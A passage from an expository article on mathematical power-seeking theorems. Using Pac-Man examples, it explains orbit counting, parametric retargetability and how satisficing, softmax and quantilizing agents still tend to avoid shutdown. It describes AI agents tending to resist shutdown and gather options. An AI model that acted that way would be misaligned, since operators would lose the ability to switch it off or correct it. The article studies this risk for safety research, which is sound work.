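# Parametric Retargetability and Power-Seeking in Agents That Do Not Maximise Expected Utility

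## How the first power-seeking theorems work

Power-seeking theorems give mathematical conditions under which most of the goals an agent could have favour actions that keep it running and leave it with many options. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. The theorems come from AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They bear on an old worry in that field that an AI system might resist its operators' attempts to switch it off, even though nobody designed it to.

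The worry rests on instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chance of reaching almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the plainest case, because an agent that still exists next year can keep working towards its goals. Keeping its present goals is another, because an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. Bostrom took the idea from Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic drives", but thought the word misleading, since most people fill in tax returns without having a drive to do so.

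Bostrom's argument doesn't assume an instinct for survival, but it leaves unclear how many goals it covers. "A wide range" could mean nearly all goals or a few conspicuous ones, and the thesis gives no way to tell which features of an environment make it true. Alexander Turner set out to supply the missing mathematics as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He told the podcast AXRP that for a time he suspected there was no clean explanation, only a collection of separate empirical facts.

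### Policies, rewards, utilities and lotteries

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces its own theorem with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, which is enough to explain the terms here. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple.

A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, for example "turn right at every fork". A *reward function* attaches a number to each state of the environment, such as 1 when Pac-Man is beside the cherry and 0 otherwise, and the agent collects the number for its current state at every moment. A *utility function* attaches numbers to outcomes instead, such as 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. An agent that is unsure what its action will lead to faces a *lottery*, which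 gives a probability for each outcome, such as a coin flip between the ghost and the cherry. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the coin flip, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. An expected utility maximiser chooses the available lottery with the highest expected utility.

A *permutation* reshuffles a utility function's numbers among the outcomes. For example, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's makes the ghost worth 5 and the cherry 10. A utility function's *orbit* is the set of all versions of it that permutations can produce.

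The orbit of this utility function has six members, because there are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a maximiser stays alive under four of the six goals and dies under two. Any three different numbers would give the same result. The agent survives under most of the goals because more of the outcomes are on the right, not because it is assumed to like fruit or life.

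### What the 2021 theorem proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this count to environments in which an action can have consequences many steps later. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, the year usually given for the theorem. It uses the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning that trains agents through reward. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each action in each state, a probability of moving to each next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, the agent cares only about its next step, and when γ is near 1, it cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present.

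Each policy produces a pattern of visits, which is how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward. An agent's options at a state are all the patterns of visits it could produce from there.

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state on average across many reward functions:

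POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward at s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose to start at s, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward at each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

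These figures depend on the assumed distribution of goals. If the only goal considered is one that rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoided this dependence by comparing each reward function only with its own permutations, which together form its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour going right over going left if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left.

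The result requires a symmetry in the environment, with the options on the right including a relabelled copy of the options on the left. If a reward function makes left strictly better, we can swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. The agent can then gain on the right everything it could have gained on the left. Going left now yields only what the copy yielded before the swap, which was less than the left originally offered, so right is strictly better under the swapped rewards. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different reward functions never become the same one. Each reward function that favours left is therefore matched with its own reward function that favours right, and at least as many favour right as favour left.

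Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for every discount rate, but it requires an exact copy of the whole set of visit patterns, and few environments contain one. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a shopper who can call a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Anything the shopper can still do after ending the friendship, they could also have done after asking for a lift, and asking keeps the lift available as well.

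The more widely applicable version concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Rewards collected before such an agent settles don't affect that average, so only the places where it could settle need to match. Shutdown is usually one of these places, because it is a terminal state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in at least one other state instead, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. With two or more alternatives, there are orbits in which more reward functions favour avoiding it. The result concerns where agents end up, so a robot that maximises average reward will tend not to stay for ever at one particular spot in a room, though it may well pass through. It can't pass through shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *On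 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses this result to answer the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving AI, since most objectives score plans that avoid shutdown more highly.

The theorem partly fits the real Pac-Man game. If a goal rewards death by the first ghost, swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 gives a goal that favours staying alive for a long time. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if the game showed the same "game over" screen however it ended. Turner agreed that the argument would then fail, and that agents maximising average reward would have no particular tendency to stay alive. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how a modeller describes the end of the game. Turner also agreed with Filan that such agents are a poor model of what one would expect in that case.

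The claim that optimal agents tend to gain power is not a tautology, because it fails in some environments. Turner and colleagues built a small environment with random rewards and two opening moves. One move leads to more power than the other (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Turner illustrates this with a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except to one spot. An upgrade would add that spot, but getting it would waste time for nearly every destination the person might want to reach.

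### What the theorem assumed

The 2021 theorem applies to an optimal agent, meaning one that has found the best policy for its reward function, in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and colleagues noted that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also acknowledged that counting every permutation equally ignores the fact that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one from an orbit at random. Some philosophers have gone further and questioned whether such theorems support any forecast about AI.

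The goals are also limited to rewards on states, which the agent adds up over time, so the model cannot represent a preference between two actions that lead to the same state. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) removes part of this restriction by allowing any utility function over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree. The agent's utility function is random, with all permutations equally likely, no region of possible goals left out and practically no chance of complete indifference. Such an agent is strictly more likely to choose one branch of the tree over another if that branch offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

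Tarsney also found that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices in this way, because goals differ in the kind of power they call for. An agent that finds nearly every outcome good mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome bad wants a better chance at the few it likes. The two can therefore choose differently when they face the same options.

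Throughout, Tarsney kept the earlier work's assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, and called it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

### Consequences, rules and virtues

Moral philosophers have long described agents that do not seem to choose this way. Suppose an AI system is halfway through a task when it learns that its operator is about to shut it down, and that a message to the operator could delay the shutdown.

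A *consequentialist* agent chooses an act by its results. It compares what would happen if it sent the message with what would happen if it did not, and does whichever leads to the outcome it ranks higher. A rule-following or *deontological* agent checks the act itself against a list of requirements and prohibitions. If the list forbids false statements, the agent will not lie, however much good a lie would do, but it might still send a true but misleading message. A *virtue-driven* agent chooses the act that expresses a character trait in the situation at hand. If the trait is honesty, the agent will avoid the misleading message too, and will try to make sure the operator understands what is going on.

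The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in the essay *Aligning to Virtues* that the difference matters for safety, because an AI with consequentialist values has an incentive to acquire power to pursue them. This puts it in conflict with people who do not share those values, or who doubt that the AI will stick to them once it is powerful. Ngo thinks this is true even if the values are an aggregate of what all humans want. Ngo considers fixed rules safer but too rigid, and proposes aiming for virtues such as integrity and kindness instead.

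If Ngo is right, the power-seeking theorems should hold for agents that rank outcomes and fail, or at least weaken, for agents that choose by rules or virtues. The 2021 theorem cannot settle this because it covers only perfect maximisers, and many agents besides rule-followers are not perfect maximisers.

### Two ways of not maximising expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure expected-utility-determined if it depends on the options only through their expected utilities, even if it does not pick the highest. For example, suppose Pac-Man assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, cherry and apple, and accepts anything worth at least 3. He then chooses the ghost or the cherry with a probability of one half each. Another such procedure picks the option with the lowest expected utility. Optimality is not essential to the count, because minimising a utility function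 amounts to maximising its negative. A Pac-Man who minimises utility therefore still ends up with a fruit under four of the six permutations.

An agent may also ignore expected utilities entirely. Turner and Tadepalli describe two such procedures, one that always goes to the ghost and one that picks among the three outcomes at random. Whatever the utility function, the first always dies and the second survives two times in three. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent tends towards the larger set of options just from knowing that it ignores expected utilities.

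An agent that obeys a few prohibitions and otherwise chooses the best expected result still relies on expected utilities for most of its choices, while an agent that consults only its rules need not calculate any. These two cases are easy to confuse when discussing rules or virtues. Tarsney leaves agents with "non-consequentialist" preferences about their own actions for separate study, but guesses that they might still, on balance, be more likely to choose power, as long as nobody knows their preferences.

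Turner said on AXRP that he thought the tendency to seek power comes from optimising over outcomes rather than from optimality itself, and that it disappears, at least without further assumptions, when an agent grades actions in themselves. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli went on to prove a theorem that replaces optimality with the condition that permuting the input that sets a procedure's aim can redirect its choices. This input does not have to be a utility function.

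## The retargetability criterion and its proof

Turner and Tadepalli state their theorem for a function f that takes a set of options and a parameter and returns a number. When f describes a decision procedure, the number is the probability that the agent picks something from the set. The parameter, written θ, is whatever input sets the procedure's aim. For Pac-Man, θ is a utility function, written as a list of three numbers, but it could also be a dial with six positions.

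The theorem compares two sets of options, A and B. In Pac-Man's case, A contains only the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A procedure favours B under θ if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ), which here means that the agent is more likely to end up with a fruit than with the ghost. The theorem concerns power only when someone applies it with B as the set of things an agent can bring about by staying alive or gaining influence, because the mathematics itself contains no notion of power.

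### Counting over an orbit

Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration, each with d entries. A permutation φ reorders the entries of a parameter θ to give φ·θ. The orbit of θ, like that of a utility function, is the set of all its permuted versions. An orbit is smaller when entries repeat. For example, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 have six versions, but 1, 0 and 0 have only three.

Sometimes Θ contains only part of an orbit. For example, Pac-Man's designer might be certain never to give him a utility function that ranks the ghost first. Turner and Tadepalli then count only the orbit members inside Θ. Here four of the six remain, and a maximiser goes for a fruit under all of them.

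An orbit-level tendency towards B, with strength n, means that the following inequality holds in every orbit:

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A)

The number n is at least 1, and the 2021 theorem about optimal agents used the case n = 1. Members under which the procedure is equally likely to choose from A and from B are left out of both counts. If this holds for every member, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ n × 0, so the procedure has a tendency of every strength.

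If we set ties aside, a tendency of strength n means that B is more likely than A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in each orbit. That is two thirds for n = 2 and about 99.8% for n = 500. With ties included, B is no less likely than A for at least the same share of the orbit.

This is the only sense of "most" in these theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical examination of the 2021 result, calls the approach "orbital" because a claim about most reward functions is a claim about most ways of permuting the rewards. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, "tends to" describes a family of objectives, not any fixed agent. A maximising Pac-Man who values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 will walk into the ghost, whatever he would do under the other permutations of these values. Whether a tendency across an orbit makes any outcome probable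 is a separate question.

### When permutations can redirect a choice

The simplest version of the criterion asks for a single permutation. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is some φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

If Pac-Man maximises utility, φ can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's. Whenever the ghost had the highest utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards.

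The same φ has to work for every parameter that favours A, so finding a suitable permutation for each parameter separately is not enough. Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure whose parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and which picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. If it instead picked B for 1 and A for the other numbers, each of the five settings that favour A would have a permutation that leads to B, because swapping that setting with 1 would do so. But all five swaps lead to the same setting, 1, and the procedure would still pick A under five settings out of six.

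This can't happen when φ is fixed. As in the 2021 proof, each parameter that favours A is paired with its own parameter that favours B, which gives a tendency of strength 1.

Retargetability usually holds in only one direction. A single permutation could redirect the maximising Pac-Man from the fruit to the ghost only if it turned all four utility functions that favour the fruit into ones that favour the ghost, but only two utility functions favour the ghost.

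To get a tendency stronger than 1, Turner and Tadepalli ask for several permutations. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever θ favours A, each of φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours B.
2. Each of these permuted parameters is still in Θ.
3. Two different permutations in the list never lead to the same parameter, even if they start from different parameters that favour A.

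The original numerical procedure is fivefold retargetable because only setting 1 favours A, and swapping 1 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 gives five different settings that favour B.

The second condition matters when the parameter is restricted. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study an agent that has learned some reward function during training. They take Θ to be the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Many permutations take a reward function out of this set, because they change the rewards of states that the agent visited in training. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any of those states, and let it choose between shutting down and doing something else. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another unvisited state leaves the training rewards unchanged,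 so the new reward function stays in Θ.

Such a swap redirects the agent if the agent can reach the other state and keep returning to it. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cares enough about the future for its discounted visits to that state to add up to more than one. The agent can visit shutdown only once, so if shutting down is still the best choice, shutdown must have the higher reward. After the swap, the state that the agent can revisit has the higher reward, and avoiding shutdown becomes the better choice.

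Each state of this kind gives one permutation. Different swaps move the high reward to different states, so the third condition holds. With n such states, the agent is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown, and in each orbit inside Θ at least n times as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a probability by assuming that training picks one of the compatible reward functions at random.

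The result fails without the third condition. In an example from the appendix of Turner and Tadepalli, the parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in that order. The procedure favours the ghost under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and favours the fruit under the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's number with either the cherry's or the apple's always redirects the procedure from the ghost to the fruit. The orbit still splits evenly, three against three, because these two permutations lead to the same three arrangements. For example, the first swap turns (1, 3, 2) into (3, 1, 2), and the second turns (2, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 2) as well.

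### The counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli's main result, theorem 3.6, is that any procedure that is n-fold retargetable from A to B has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B. The proof takes only a few steps.

For any orbit, let O(A) be the set of members that favour A, and O(B) the set that favour B. Applying φ₁ to each member of O(A) gives parameters that favour B, by the first condition, and lie in Θ, by the second. Permuting a parameter never leads out of its orbit, so these parameters all belong to O(B). There are exactly as many of them as there are members of O(A), because φ₁ is invertible and so maps different parameters to different parameters.

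Repeating this with φ₂, …, φₙ gives n groups of parameters inside O(B), each as large as O(A). No parameter belongs to two groups, by the third condition, so O(B) has at least n times as many members as O(A). The orbit was arbitrary, so this holds for every orbit, which proves the theorem.

In the Pac-Man example, one permutation swaps the ghost's utility with the cherry's, and the other swaps the ghost's with the apple's. Under the six utility functions, a maximiser chooses as follows.

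| Ghost, cherry, apple | How to obtain it | Best outcome | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | starting point | ghost | A |
| 5, 10, 0 | from 10, 5, 0 by swapping ghost and cherry | cherry | B |
| 0, 5, 10 | from 10, 5, 0 by swapping ghost and apple | apple | B |
| 10, 0, 5 | starting point | ghost | A |
| 0, 10, 5 | from 10, 0, 5 by swapping ghost and cherry | cherry | B |
| 5, 0, 10 | from 10, 0, 5 by swapping ghost and apple | apple | B |

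O(A) consists of the two starting points. The first swap turns them into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and the second turns them into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These pairs don't overlap, so at least four members favour B, and in this example exactly four do.

The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally, so it doesn't matter whether the agent maximises anything, whether it can see the whole environment, or how many states the environment has. Turner and Tadepalli stress that this lets them draw conclusions about most parameters even when nobody could compute the agent's decision for any particular one. But someone has to establish the three conditions first, and that can be hard for a complicated procedure.

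### Copies of a set of options

For many procedures, Turner and Tadepalli derive the three conditions from the structure of the options. They write each option as a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. With three outcomes, (1, 0, 0) means the first outcome for certain, and (0, 0.3, 0.7) means a 30% chance of the second and a 70% chance of the third. A permutation relabels lotteries just as it relabels utility functions, so swapping the first two outcomes turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0).

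B *contains n copies* of A if there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ, each its own inverse, such that each φᵢ maps A to a subset Bᵢ of B and maps every other Bⱼ to itself. In the Pac-Man example, the set of fruits contains two copies of the set containing only the ghost. One permutation swaps the ghost and the cherry and leaves the apple in place, and the other swaps the ghost and the apple and leaves the cherry in place.

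Copies in the options produce retargetability if the procedure and the full menu of options, written C, meet three requirements. First, each φᵢ must map C to itself, so that the agent faces the same menu after the relabelling. Second, adding options to a set must never make the agent less likely to pick something from that set, which is true of any probability. Third, the procedure must have *joint-permutation invariance*, which means that the probabilities stay the same if we relabel the options and the utility function in the same way. For example, Pac-Man can't favour the cherry merely because it is a cherry. If he picks the ghost with probability 0.9 under some utility function, he must pick the cherry with probability 0.9 once the two have exchanged utilities.

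Now suppose that the procedure favours A under a utility function u. Joint-permutation invariance says that the agent picks from Bᵢ under φᵢ·u exactly as often as it picked from A under u. Since φᵢ undoes itself, it also says that the agent picks from A under φᵢ·u exactly as often as it picked from Bᵢ under u. Putting these together gives

f(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ f(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = f(A | u) > f(B | u) ≥ f(Bᵢ | u) = f(A | φᵢ·u).

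So the procedure favours B under φᵢ·u, which is the first condition. The second is automatic if Θ contains all utility functions.

The third condition is where the copies have to leave one another in place. Suppose that two utility functions u and v both favour A, and that φᵢ·u and φⱼ·v are the same utility function, with i and j different. Then

f(A | v) = f(Bⱼ | φⱼ·v) = f(Bⱼ | φᵢ·u) = f(Bⱼ | u) ≤ f(B | u) < f(A | u).

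The third equality holds because φᵢ doesn't move Bⱼ. The same argument with u and v swapped shows that f(A | u) < f(A | v). These two results can't both be true, so the two permuted functions must differ.

With a single copy, the argument only requires the agent to pick the copy of A under the permuted utility function at least as often as it picked A under the original one. A procedure with a built-in bias towards B can therefore still have the tendency, but the argument fails if the procedure is biased strongly enough towards A.

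In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured that the tendency grows in proportion to the number of options. If there are 500 times as many options on the right as on the left, for example, the reward functions that favour right should outnumber those that favour left by at least 500 to one. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for optimal agents, counting copies instead of single options.

### Why having more options is not enough

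The claim that agents tend to choose from the larger set is correct when outcomes are certain, as in Pac-Man, but can fail when the options are gambles. Turner and Tadepalli use roughly this claim as shorthand.

Let A contain only the option that gives the first outcome for certain, (1, 0, 0). Let B contain two gambles over the other outcomes, (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7, 0.3). B has twice as many options as A. Suppose that the agent maximises expected utility and that the three outcomes have utilities 10, 8 and 0 in some order.

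| Utilities of outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Value of A | Best value in B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 10, 0, 8 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 8, 10, 0 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 8, 0, 10 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 0, 10, 8 | 0 | 9.4 | B |
| 0, 8, 10 | 0 | 9.4 | B |

The agent chooses from the smaller set in four of the six cases. B contains no copy of A, because relabelling outcomes can change which outcome has which probability but can't turn a certainty into a gamble. When the first outcome is worth 8, the agent prefers getting it for certain to a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of nothing.

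The result depends on the utilities. If the middle one is 5 instead of 8, the certain 5 loses to the gamble worth 7, and B wins four cases out of six. A, the smaller set, wins more cases than B whenever the middle utility is above 7. An orbit-level tendency must hold in every orbit, so the orbit in the table is enough to rule it out. If B instead offered a choice between the second and third outcomes, each for certain, it would contain two copies of A, and a maximiser would choose B in four cases out of six for any three different utilities.

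For a real system, then, someone has to show that the options the agent has without the power reappear, relabelled, among the options it has with the power. Showing that power gives the agent more options isn't enough. The relabelling is fairly easy to show for shutdown, which is a single terminal state in these models. It is harder for deceiving or manipulating people, since it isn't obvious which part of a model's state space would count as deception.

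### Tendencies can run in a circle

Orbit-level tendencies do not always form a ranking, although Turner and Tadepalli write them with a "greater than or equal to" sign, which suggests that they do. The commenter paulom, who wanted such a ranking for the essay *Natural Abstraction* (2023), found that procedures can tend to choose B over A and C over B without tending to choose C over A.

The example has three options and a parameter with three settings, all in one orbit. Scaling the numbers to add up to 1 gives the following probabilities for the procedure's choices.

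| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Option 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Option 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Option 1 is more likely than option 2 under settings 2 and 3. Option 2 is more likely than option 3 under settings 1 and 3. Option 3 is more likely than option 1 under settings 1 and 2. Each comparison reverses under the remaining setting. The three majority comparisons form a cycle, as majority votes can when three voters rank three candidates differently.

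The example meets the full criterion. Only setting 1 favours option 2 over option 1, and two permutations take setting 1 to settings 2 and 3, both of which favour option 1. The procedure is therefore twofold retargetable from option 2 to option 1. By the same reasoning, it is twofold retargetable from option 3 to option 2 and from option 1 to option 3.

Turner and Tadepalli's proofs don't rely on tendencies forming a ranking. The two show only that a tendency still holds if we replace the favoured side with something at least as likely under every setting, or the other side with something at most as likely. Tendencies that come from set copies also can't form a circle when each set contains at least two non-overlapping copies of the one before, because B would be at least twice as large as A, C at least twice as large as B, and A at least twice as large as C, which is impossible. But retargetability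 can have other sources, so each pair of option sets needs its own argument.

### Procedures that ignore their parameter

Turner and Tadepalli's example of a procedure that is not retargetable is a Pac-Man who always goes to the ghost. He favours A under every parameter setting, so no permutation of the parameters changes this.

A Pac-Man who always picks a fruit also ignores his utility function, but he satisfies the definition. All three conditions apply only to parameters that make him favour A. No parameter does, so the conditions hold automatically, and he counts as n-fold retargetable from A to B for every n. A Pac-Man who picks among the three outcomes at random also favours B under every parameter setting, so he qualifies for the same reason. Turner and Tadepalli call the random case "trivially" retargetable.

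The technical term is therefore broader than the ordinary word. We would not normally call an agent retargetable if no input changes what it does. The theorem still holds for such an agent, because an agent that always chooses from B does choose from B under most parameter settings. But a built-in bias towards B explains this choice, rather than the parameter.

Turner and Tadepalli present retargetability as a sufficient condition for an orbit-level tendency. They don't claim that it is necessary, and for tendencies stronger than 1 it isn't. Suppose the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 are the only possible parameters, and Pac-Man goes to the ghost under 10, 5, 0 and under 0, 10, 5, but to a fruit under the other four. He then favours B by four arrangements to two, which is a tendency of strength 2.

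For this Pac-Man to be twofold retargetable, there would have to be two permutations that each turn both of his ghost settings into fruit settings. Only the three permutations that swap two outcomes do this. Swapping the ghost and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 5. Swapping the ghost and the apple gives 0, 5, 10 and 5, 10, 0. Swapping the cherry and the apple gives 10, 0, 5 and 0, 5, 10. Any two of these swaps share a result, so the third condition fails. This Pac-Man therefore isn't twofold retargetable, but he still survives in two thirds of his settings.

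## Softmax, satisficing, quantilizing and worst-case rules

Some AI safety researchers hope that an agent that settles for a good result rather than the best one would have less reason to seek power. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, presented such agents as especially useful for averting harmful instrumental goals. Whether this works depends on what the agent does instead of maximising.

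Turner and Tadepalli examined seven rules for choosing in an appendix. By their proposition A.11, if B contains n copies of A, and the relabellings that produce the copies leave the full menu of options unchanged, then each of the seven rules has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B.

Two of the seven rules are versions of maximising that differ only in how they treat ties. The first checks whether a set contains a best option, so two sets can both pass. The second picks at random among the best options. If Pac-Man values the ghost, the cherry and the apple equally, the set containing the ghost ties with the set of fruits under the first version, while under the second he goes for a fruit two times out of three. The third rule minimises expected utility.

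### Four milder ways to choose

A *softmax* agent, which Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann-rational, can choose any option but is more likely to choose better ones. The probability of an option x is

exp(expected utility of x / T) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all options).

T is a positive number called the temperature. When T is near zero, the agent almost always picks the best option, and when T is very high, it picks almost at random.

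At temperature 1, a softmax Pac-Man who values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 goes to the ghost with probability .993. If we swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's, that probability falls to .007, and if the ghost is worth 0, the probability is about .00005. The ghost has each of the three utilities in two of the six permutations, so the agent favours the fruit in four and the ghost in two, just as a maximiser does.

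A *best-of-k* agent draws k options uniformly at random, with replacement, and takes the best of them. With three possible outcomes and k = 2, Pac-Man gets his favourite five times in nine, because he misses it only when neither draw produces it. He gets the middle outcome three times in nine and the worst one once in nine.

A *satisficer* picks at random among the options whose expected utility is at or above some threshold. Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a model of how creatures with limited abilities choose. The Pac-Man who accepts anything worth at least 3 is a satisficer. If the ghost is worth 10 or 5, he chooses with equal probability between the ghost and the one fruit that qualifies, and if the ghost is worth 0, he always takes a fruit.

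A *quantilizer*, which Taylor introduced, starts from a *base distribution*, which lists how likely each option is before the agent considers utility. The agent ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the base probability, and draws from that share. With q = 0.1, for example, it draws from the best tenth. Proposition A.11 covers only quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. Suppose q is 1/2 and each of Pac-Man's three outcomes has a base probability of 1/3. The top half contains all of his favourite outcome's probability and half of his second favourite's, so he picks the favourite two times in three.

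The table gives the probability that Pac-Man goes to the ghost under each rule. Every column covers two of the six permutations.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Permutations favouring fruit / ghost / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | .993 | .007 | about 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Best of two draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
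| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Quantilize, equal base, q = 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour the fruit under each of their four example rules, but by their own figures, the satisficer strictly favours the fruit in only two of the six permutations and ties in the other four. The proposition still holds for the satisficer because no permutation favours the ghost, so the two that favour the fruit are enough for a tendency of any strength.

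The satisficer's threshold changes the count. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, and Pac-Man behaves exactly like a maximiser. With a threshold of 0, everything qualifies, and he takes a fruit two times in three under all six permutations. With a threshold of 11, nothing qualifies, so Turner and Tadepalli's formula assigns both sets a probability of zero, and every permutation is a tie.

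Softmax changes similarly as the temperature rises. Above a temperature of about 10.4, even a Pac-Man who values the ghost at 10 is more likely to get one of the two fruits than the ghost, so all six permutations favour the fruit. By this measure, an agent that barely responds to its utility function has a stronger tendency to survive than one that maximises.

In every row of the table, the three probabilities add up to 1, so Pac-Man's chance of dying, averaged over the six permutations, is exactly one third. The same is true of any rule that always picks something and ignores the names of the outcomes, because each outcome takes each place in the ranking equally often. Milder optimisation spreads the deaths more evenly over the possible goals but doesn't change this average. With one ghost and 99 fruits, the average would be one in a hundred under all these rules.

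### Why every expected-utility rule is alike

Turner and Tadepalli prove most of proposition A.11 by showing that each rule is expected-utility-determined. Their theorem A.13 applies to every expected-utility-determined rule, not only those in the proposition.

The definition allows a rule to use two lists of numbers, the expected utilities of the options in the set under consideration and those of all the options on the menu. Repeated numbers count separately, and the rule may also use the number of options in each set. But the lists have no order or labels, so the rule cannot depend on which number belongs to the ghost.

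The argument from set copies requires the decision rule to satisfy joint-permutation invariance and *order preservation*. Order preservation means that adding options to a set never makes the agent less likely to choose from it, which is true of any rule that returns probabilities.

Expected-utility-determined rules have joint-permutation invariance because of how we calculate an expected utility. If the ghost, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0, a coin flip between the ghost and the cherry is worth 7.5. Now swap the cherry and the apple in both the lottery and the utility function. The coin flip is now between the ghost and the apple, the apple is worth 5, and the expected utility is still 7.5. In general, if a lottery gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and the agent values it at uᵢ, the expected utility is

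p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p_d u_d,

and relabelling both only changes the order in which we add the terms. A rule that takes in nothing but these sums must therefore choose in the same way before and after.

Some agents have the power-seeking tendency even though they aren't trying to do well in any ordinary sense. One such agent accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, and picks a plan at random if there are none. Another draws a target number at random and chooses the plan whose expected utility is closest to it.

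Combining these rules doesn't remove the tendency either. Turner and Tadepalli show that both conditions still hold when the outputs of several such rules go into any function that never decreases as one of its inputs increases. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between softmax and satisficing therefore has the tendency too. It's hard to see how a designer could avoid it by rearranging expected utilities, as long as the options contain the copies and we count every permutation of the utility function.

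For six of the seven rules, Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to a designer who is uncertain about the agent's utility function. The orbit then consists of permuted beliefs instead of permuted utility functions, and most of the proof checks that the averages involved are well defined. Suppose a designer is 80% sure that a maximising Pac-Man likes the cherry best, and otherwise expects him to like the ghost best, so that the designer's probability that he dies is 20%. Permuting the outcomes gives six beliefs. The probability of death is 80% under two of them, 20% under two and zero under two, so he is more likely to eat fruit than to die under four of the six.

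### Choosing by the worst case

The two conditions don't refer to expected utility, so they can also hold for rules that don't use it. A *maximin* agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Suppose that it breaks ties at random.

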